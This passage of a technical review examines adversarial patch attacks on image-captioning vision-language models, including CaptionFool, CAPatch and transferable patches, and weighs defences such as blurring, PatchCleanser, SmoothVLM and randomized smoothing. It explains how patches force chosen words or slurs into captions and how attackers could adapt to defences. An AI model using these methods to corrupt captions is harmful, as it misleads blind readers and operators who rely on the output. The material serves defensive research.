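| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.806 | 0.642 | 0.695 | 0.719 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.728 | 0.843 | 0.704 | 0.730 |
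| Flamingo | 0.729 | 0.757 | 0.870 | 0.731 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.678 | 0.748 | 0.726 | 0.837 |

A patch made for another model raised the score by 50% to 79% as much as the model's own patch did. The target caption, "Unknown", makes this task easier because a model might well write something close to it when it cannot make sense of a picture. A patch that merely confused the second model could therefore raise the score without transferring anything specific, so these figures may not show better transfer than CAPatch's 31.3% for replaced captions, although they are much higher. A test with "A photo of a cat" would show whether the patch transfers a specific caption or only confuses the model, but Liu and colleagues report transfer only for their default target.

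A further result casts doubt on how universal the patches are. A patch built for LLaVA-1.5 on COCO pictures scored 0.812 for captions of COCO pictures but only 0.563 on pictures from VQAv2, a collection of questions about images. VQAv2's photographs also come from COCO, so a difference in the kind of picture probably doesn't explain the drop. The patch may work best on the pictures used to build it, and the main scores may include those pictures. Parekh's test avoids this problem because its photographs came from a different collection.

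On clean COCO pictures, Liu and colleagues report the same scores as Ai and colleagues, to three decimal places, for LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 on all three tasks. But Liu and colleagues say they measured similarity with Sentence-BERT, while Ai and colleagues say they used CLIP, and two different text encoders are very unlikely to produce identical scores. One group may have reused the other's figures or misnamed its encoder, so the attacked scores in the two studies are not safe to compare.

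### A texture over the whole picture and an altered prompt

Fang, Fang and Wang (2026), in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, present a universal targeted attack that they sometimes call a patch, although it faintly tiles a texture 64 pixels wide over the entire picture. They give the limit on the change to each pixel value as 8 levels out of 255 in one place and 16 in another. The attack also shifts the vectors into which the model converts the user's prompt.

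The attack scores highest when it changes both the picture and the prompt. For LLaVA's captions of generated pictures, the average similarity to "I am sorry" was 0.420 without an attack, 0.752 with only the picture changed, 0.741 with only the prompt changed, and 0.896 with both changed. Someone who uploads a picture to a captioning service usually cannot change its prompt, so the picture-only score of 0.752 is the relevant one for captioning.

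Fang and colleagues assume an attacker who sees only the model's text output. Such an attacker could not shift the prompt's vectors, because a closed service accepts words and converts them to vectors internally. The loss also uses the probability of the target text, which this attacker could not see.

They report captioning scores for six target texts on Flamingo, with COCO pictures.

| Target text | Clean | Attacked |
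|---|---|---|
| "I am sorry" | 0.427 | 0.877 |
| "Not sure" | 0.420 | 0.872 |
| "Unknown" | 0.415 | 0.867 |
| "Too late" | 0.410 | 0.862 |
| "Very good" | 0.438 | 0.857 |
| "Metaphor" | 0.395 | 0.852 |

In these figures, the scores for "I am sorry" exceed those for "Unknown" by exactly 0.010 on all four tasks, for each of the three attacks compared. Three of the other targets also differ from "Unknown" by a fixed amount throughout. In the main results for LLaVA on COCO, the new attack beats one rival by exactly 0.050 on every task. Separate measurements would almost never line up this way. Fang and colleagues do not explain the pattern, so their scores are weak evidence until someone repeats the experiment.

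The same caution applies to their transfer results on closed models. They report success rates of 38% on GPT-4o, 41% on Gemini 2.0 and 50% on Claude 3.5, using examples computed on LLaVA, but don't explain how they applied the altered prompt vectors to models whose internals they could not access. All three models are several generations old. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* uses stricter scoring, which is a more useful guide to how much specific content reaches a closed model. Even when the attacker computed new noise for each picture, only 13% of GPT-4o's descriptions contained every target keyword.

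### Patches that only disrupt

The clearest case of a universal patch that transfers comes from robot-control models. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) tests a patch computed on OpenVLA-7B against versions of the same model that other researchers had fine-tuned. In simulation, one version completed 98.25% of its tasks without the patch and 5.75% with it. It completed 40.25% with a patch computed on a model that had learned from real robots. Four more specialised versions were less affected, completing on average 43.5% of tasks under the first patch and 61.5% under the second. The attackers tried only to make the robots fail, not to make them perform a chosen action, and all these models descend from one parent. The result shows that disruption can transfer between closely related models, and suggests that a patch for one open captioner might also disrupt its fine-tuned descendants.

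Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) attacked CLIP in *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models*. CLIP matches pictures with texts, and many vision-language models reuse its image encoder. The researchers treated each text as a class label. For each picture, their algorithm found the closest texts that did not describe it, then changed a shared patch until those texts ranked above the correct ones. It made repeated passes over many pictures to get one patch for all of them.

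Zheng and colleagues report that the patch transfers across datasets, tasks and models. But the wrong texts differ from picture to picture, so the patch pushes each picture away from its own description without pulling all of them towards one sentence. A targeted version would replace the wrong texts with one text the attacker chose. If that version worked on CLIP's image encoder, attackers could try it on any captioner that uses the same encoder, although CAPatch's results suggest that the decoder would still limit its effect.

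### Repeating CaptionFool

No one seems to have published a replication of CaptionFool, on BLIP or any other model. Without Parekh's code, anyone repeating the study has to rebuild the attack from its description and guess the missing details.

The studies described here also do not report a universal patch that forces a chosen word on a captioner that people commonly use in 2026. The newest models they name are from 2024 and early 2025, and where they test those models, they either compute a new pattern for each picture or spread the change over the whole image.

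A replication could start with BLIP and the harmless target words, then test each pattern unchanged on LLaVA-1.5, whose image grid matches BLIP's, and on BLIP-2, which uses a different grid. Counting changed captions and target words separately would show whether the patterns can still produce the target words on those models or only disrupt the captions. The researchers could then compute new patterns on a recent open model such as Qwen3-VL-8B. If those failed even with full access to the weights, the weakness would probably lie in BLIP's design or training. If they worked, the next step would be to test closed models with similar encoders.

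## Defences and what they can guarantee for captions

Parekh did not test any defences against CaptionFool and left that to future work. The available evidence therefore comes from tests on other attacks and from the way CaptionFool works. The attack changes a few squares strongly, keeps them in the same places in every picture, and needs to force only one word. Researchers designed most defences for other settings, such as faint noise over a whole picture, a single connected patch, or models that output a label.

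### Changing the picture before the model reads it

The defences that need the least computation alter every incoming picture to try to damage the attacker's pattern more than the photograph. Zhang and colleagues tested three of these on CAPatch, their printable patch. JPEG compression discards fine detail, bit-depth reduction rounds colours to fewer levels, and median blur replaces each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours. At high strength, these changes somewhat reduced the attack's success but also worsened the captions of clean photographs.

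Zhang and colleagues attribute the patch's resilience to its training, which favoured smooth patterns and included random transformations. A row of four pixels shows why smoothness helps. Suppose the encoder's weights are 1, −1, 1 and −1, the attacker's pixel values are 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the photograph's pixels on either side are 0.5. The weighted sum is 2. A three-pixel median blur changes the attacker's values to 0.5, 1, 0 and 0.5, which lowers the sum to −1. If the pattern is instead a coarser 1, 1, 0 and 0, with weights of 1, 1, −1 and −1, the same blur leaves it unchanged and the sum stays at 2.

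CaptionFool's optimisation does not reward smoothness, so blur and compression may damage its pattern more than they damaged CAPatch's. An attacker who expected blurring could include it in the optimisation.

Ai and colleagues ran similar tests on HardPatch, their query-based attack. The table gives the similarity between BLIP-2's output and the target text, averaged over captioning, classification and question answering. Clean pictures average 0.45. The last column shows how much of the attack's gain over that baseline remained.

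| Change to the picture | Similarity to target | Gain that survived |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.835 | 100% |
| Colour distortion | 0.777 | 85% |
| JPEG compression | 0.762 | 81% |
| Smoothing | 0.748 | 77% |
| Patch diffusion | 0.725 | 71% |

Random rotation lowered the similarity of BLIP-2's COCO captions to the attack's target from 0.833 to 0.779. These averages may understate the defence's effect, because a caption that misses the target completely still scores about 0.45. They also don't measure how rotation affects captions for unpatched images.

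#### A small random shift

Because CaptionFool depends on the encoder's grid, a gentler defence might be to shift the picture at random before dividing it into squares. The software could trim a random 0 to 15 pixels from each of the left and top edges and pad the opposite edges. The altered squares would then line up with the grid only one time in 256. This could be very effective, since a one-pixel shift nearly eliminated comparable attacks on classifiers. It would remove at most 4% of the picture's width and height, so captions for unaltered pictures should barely change.

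This defence has not been tested against CaptionFool. In the closest test, Fang and colleagues tried a defence that resizes and pads pictures by random amounts, and they report that their attack withstood it better than rival attacks did. But their noise covers the whole picture, and part of their attack is in the prompt, which changes to the picture do not affect.

An attacker could respond by optimising the pattern over many random shifts. Judging by Shao's movable patches, this might require a much larger and more visible pattern.

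### Finding the altered squares

A defender could also locate the altered squares and blank them out. This might be easy against CaptionFool as published, because it selects squares using the attention BLIP gives to ordinary photographs. Anyone with the model can repeat the calculation on other photographs and will probably get a similar list. Blanking seven squares hides only 1.2% of the picture. But an attacker who anticipated this defence could use other squares, and tests on classifiers suggest that position has little effect on whether an attack succeeds.

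Because the pattern repeats, a service that received many attacked uploads could also look for it by comparing them. This would not help with the first attacked picture, or if the attacker computed a new pattern for each upload.

A detector could instead look for squares that receive unusually high attention, but it would need to distinguish altered squares from the attention sinks that occur naturally in clean photographs. It could also miss attacks that work in other ways, as some of the patches in Lovisotto and colleagues' tests seemed to. If CaptionFool's attention loss contributes little to its attack, the squares it alters may not receive unusually high attention.

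### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masks

Certified defences come with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the output. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) provides such a proof for image classifiers facing one patch. The proof holds wherever the attacker puts the patch and whatever pixels it contains, even if the attacker knows the defence, but the defender must know the patch's maximum size.

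The defence uses a set of masks, which are blank squares at fixed positions. The masks overlap enough that any permitted patch fits completely under at least one of them. For a patch 32 pixels wide on a 224-pixel picture, or 2% of its area, the default is 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide. The defence then works as follows:

1. Classify the picture under each mask separately. If all 36 labels agree, output that label.
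2. If they disagree, take each mask that gave a minority label. Keep it in place and add each of the 36 masks in turn. If all the results match the minority label, output it.
3. If no minority label passes, output the most common label from step 1.

Suppose a patch makes a classifier label a photograph of a bus as a balloon. Most masks leave the patch visible and give "balloon", but the one that covers it gives "bus". With that mask in place, adding any other mask still gives "bus", so this label passes step 2. If a different mask covers only part of the patch and gives "kite", that label fails step 2, because one of the added masks covers the whole patch and changes the output to "bus".

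The proof requires the classifier to label the clean photograph correctly under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, that means checking 666 masked versions, including those with a single mask. Researchers can do this without running an attack, but they need the correct label. They can therefore measure what share of a labelled test set is safe, but this does not certify new pictures.

With a vision transformer on ImageNet, PatchCleanser correctly labelled 83.9% of clean photographs, compared with 84.8% for the undefended model. Its proof of robustness covered 62.1% of photographs against one patch covering 2% of the image. Each photograph took about 0.67 seconds to process. Using fewer masks cut this to 0.08 seconds but lowered the certified share to 44.3%.

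An earlier defence, PatchGuard, uses a network in which each feature depends on only a small part of the picture, so a patch can corrupt only a few features. In the comparison by Xiang and colleagues, PatchGuard labelled 54.6% of clean photographs correctly and had a certified share of 26.0% for the same patch size. BLIP's encoder uses global attention, so it would need a different design to use this approach.

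### Seven scattered squares

PatchCleanser's guarantee for one patch does not cover seven separate squares. An attacker can choose 7 of BLIP's 576 squares in about 4 × 10¹⁵ ways. One large mask covers many positions, so the defender does not need a separate mask for each choice, but the number of combinations is still impractically large.

On BLIP's 384-pixel image, PatchCleanser's rules would give 36 masks, each 77 pixels wide. Covering seven scattered squares could take seven masks at once, and there are about 8.3 million ways to choose them. At about 19 milliseconds per masked image, the rate implied by PatchCleanser's timing, step 1 alone would take 43 hours for one image, and longer if a caption had to be generated each time.

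Xiang and colleagues explain that certifying against K patches requires correct predictions under every combination of 2K masks. For seven square patches, there are 3.8 billion combinations of 14 masks. Some would hide more than half the picture, and few captions would still be correct with that much hidden.

Certification was much harder against two patches than against one, even when the total area was the same. The defence certified 63.2% of 500 ImageNet photographs against one patch covering 2% of the picture, but only 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each.

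Another defence, randomised ablation, does not depend on where the altered squares are. It shows a model many copies of a picture, each with only a random part visible, and takes the most common answer. A copy that shows none of the altered squares is safe. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) cites this method for attacks on a few pixels.

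If the attacker alters seven of 576 squares, most copies are safe only if each shows at most 54 squares, or 9% of the picture. A classifier might still recognise a large object from so little, but a captioner would struggle to describe a scene.

### Why captions rarely agree

Zhang and colleagues also tested PatchGuard and PatchCleanser on CAPatch. Both defences slightly lowered the attack's success and slightly worsened the captions of clean photographs. The researchers attribute PatchGuard's weak effect to the decoder, which processes the features with a recurrent network and focuses on a small area for each word.

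PatchCleanser has a different problem, because it relies on exact agreement. A captioner might describe the same photograph as "a bus on a street" under one mask and "a red bus on a road" under another. Step 1 counts these as a disagreement, even with no attack. In step 2, a mask that hides the patch also fails, because the wording changes again as the second mask moves. The defence then falls back on the most common caption from step 1, which may be the attacker's, since most masks leave the patch visible.

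Comparing meanings instead of exact words would help, but the similarity threshold is hard to set. A strict threshold might treat "a bus" and "a red bus" as different, while a lenient one might treat "a person on a motorcycle" and "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle" as the same and miss the word that CaptionFool inserted.

#### Certifying one word at a time

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser's double masking to classifiers that give an image several labels. A defender could treat a caption similarly, as a set of labels for whether each word appears in it.

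This would suit a list of forbidden words. A captioner is very unlikely to use a slur to describe an ordinary photograph of a bus, whichever two masks cover the photograph. If the slur appears in none of the masked captions, PatchCleanser's proof would apply to the question "Does this slur appear?", and no single patch within the size limit could change the answer to yes.

A simpler rule would keep a word only if it appears under every mask. At least one mask hides the patch completely, so a word that depends on the patch would disappear. But a real bottle would also disappear from the caption if one mask covered it. Both rules are extrapolations from the proof for labels and still assume one connected patch.

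#### Refusing to caption

A defence can also raise an alarm when the model's outputs for masked copies of an image differ, without trying to recover the correct answer. Xiang and colleagues tested one such method, Minority Reports, on ImageNet. At the most cautious setting, its certified share was 74.3%, higher than PatchCleanser's, because detecting an attack is easier than undoing it.

An attacker can then block the output by triggering the alarm. A missing description is better for a blind reader than an insulting one, but a missing entry in a surveillance log may be what an intruder wants. The test would also raise many false alarms on captioners unless it allowed for ordinary differences in wording.

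### Voting over damaged copies

In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed SmoothVLM to defend models that generate text. They first attacked LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 with patches. One attack made the encoder's output resemble its output for a different picture, such as one of a weapon. The other directly increased the probability of harmful text.

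They then blanked random pixels inside the patches and found that the attacks often failed. A real defender would not know where the patch was, so SmoothVLM blanks between 5% and 20% of pixels across the whole picture. It repeats this several times with different random pixels, takes a vote on whether the model's replies show an attack, and returns one of the replies that match the result.

With ten copies, the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time on 300 pictures where they had previously worked. The replies recovered the original content in 67.3% to 95.0% of cases, so about a third still lost it in the worst setting. Using more copies also weakened attacks with two patches, but Sun and colleagues did not test seven scattered squares.

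#### What the vote can guarantee

If each copy independently defeats the attack with probability α, the vote over N copies succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2, rounded up, to N.

Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies from N. With ten copies and a tie counted as a success, the vote succeeds 99.4% of the time if α is 0.8 and 83% if α is 0.6. If α is 0.4, it succeeds only 37% of the time, which is worse than using one copy.

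The formula is exact, but α depends on how fragile the patch is. Sun and colleagues assume that a patch usually fails once it has lost some share of its pixels. CaptionFool's seven squares contain 1,792 pixels, so blanking 20% of the picture removes about 358 of them, rarely more than 50 above or below that. If the patch fails after losing 15% of its pixels, nearly every blanked copy disables it, but if it can withstand losing up to 25%, almost none does. The guarantee therefore depends on the patch's fragility, which defenders can measure for known attacks but cannot prove for new ones.

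Sun and colleagues also tried to make a patch that could withstand random blanking by including the blanking in the optimisation. The loss did not reach the required level in 8,000 steps, which took about 50 minutes on one graphics processor. They suggest that forcing a sequence of words leaves an attacker less room to adapt than changing a single label.

This argument is weaker for CaptionFool, which mainly has to force one word. CAPatch was also trained to withstand random transformations while forcing a whole sentence, although the models it attacked had older decoders.

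A more practical problem with the vote is that SmoothVLM's judge, a language model, checks whether each reply means the same as the attacker's target text, which a real defender would not know. A general test for harmful language could replace the judge when the target is a slur, but it would not detect a false "balloon" in a caption.

### Certificates for generated text

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, avoid the need to know the target by grouping replies according to meaning. They build on randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. If that answer has probability p, above one half, no change to the picture shorter than

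R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

For text, a second language model acts as a judge and compares each reply with those already collected. A reply that matches an earlier one in meaning adds a vote to its group, and any other reply starts a new group. Seferis and colleagues also correct for the judge's mistakes. When there are two possible kinds of answer, the corrected lower bound on the winning group's share of votes is (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), where q is the uncorrected bound and ε is the probability that the judge is wrong. For example, if q is 0.90 and ε is 0.05, the corrected bound is 0.94.

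Captions can fall into more than two groups, and two captions that each match a third in meaning may not match each other. A judge might match "a dog on grass" with "a dog and a ball on grass", and match that with "a ball on grass", but not match the first with the last. The groups could then depend on the order in which the captions arrive.

Their experiment used the simpler question of whether LLaVA 1.6's replies to harmful requests were harmful. On four GPUs, 100 noisy copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds. The certified radius with 100 copies was about half that with 10,000.

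#### How far the certificate reaches

CaptionFool's change is probably far too strong for such a certificate to cover. The experiment used σ = 0.5. Even if all 10,000 copies gave the same answer, the test's confidence level would limit p to about 0.9993 and R to about 1.6, assuming pixel values run from 0 to 1.

If CaptionFool changes each of its 5,376 colour values by 0.5, the length of the change is 0.5 × √5,376, or about 37, which is more than 20 times the limit of 1.6. To stay within that limit, the attacker could change each value by only about 6 levels out of 255.

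The certificate also does not cover many faint attacks. Changing every colour value in a 384-pixel picture by 8 levels gives a total change with a length of about 21, because the small changes add up over the whole picture.

The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current certificates apply most naturally to individual parts of a model, such as its image encoder. Certifying the whole process, including word-by-word generation, "remains challenging".

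### Training a more robust encoder

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks and adjusts its weights to resist them. *PDA* (2026), a paper on defending vision-language models, cites the example of Robust CLIP, which fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder so that a slightly altered picture produces nearly the same vectors as the original. Models that use CLIP can then adopt the new encoder. BLIP has its own encoder, which would need separate fine-tuning.

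A model that resists faint noise may still be vulnerable to strong adversarial patches, as Fu and colleagues found when they compared vision transformers with convolutional networks. Conversely, SmoothVLM is designed to defend against patches, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves models vulnerable to faint noise.

Training directly against CaptionFool would be a better match. Its patterns take little compute to produce, and the developer could add each one to any number of training photographs while keeping their correct captions. The developer would have to vary the patterns' positions, or the model might learn to ignore only the same seven squares. They would also need to compute new patterns as the weights changed, because a model that resists old patterns may still be vulnerable to new ones.

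Zhang and colleagues suggest adversarial training as a possible defence for captioners but do not test it. Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on clean pictures, so a test would need to measure caption quality as well as attack success.

### Checking the finished caption

Operators can also check a caption before publishing it. A word filter takes little compute and would stop any slur on its list, but it would miss unfamiliar slang and every harmless word the attacker inserts.

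BLIP's own matching mode, which predicts whether a sentence fits a picture, may fail as a second check because it uses the same image encoder as the captioner. If the altered squares make the encoder's output resemble its output for a balloon, the matching mode may classify "a balloon" as a match. A useful check needs a different encoder, or a copy of the picture in which the attack no longer works.

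The version of this check that needs the least computation would caption the picture twice, once after shifting it by eight pixels, and flag any noun that appears in only one caption. This is untested on CaptionFool, and it would also flag some clean photographs because captioners do not always mention the same objects.

A second captioning model would make the attack harder still. CAPatch's full-sentence attack usually failed on models it wasn't optimised for, so two captioners would often disagree on an attacked picture. To reduce false alarms, the second model could write a long description, and the software could check whether that description mentions every object in BLIP's short caption. But an attacker with access to both models could optimise one pattern against both, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

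Comparing two captions works less well when the attack removes something from the caption. CAPatch usually made other captioners leave out people as well. If both models leave out the person, their captions may agree, and the check will not detect the attack.
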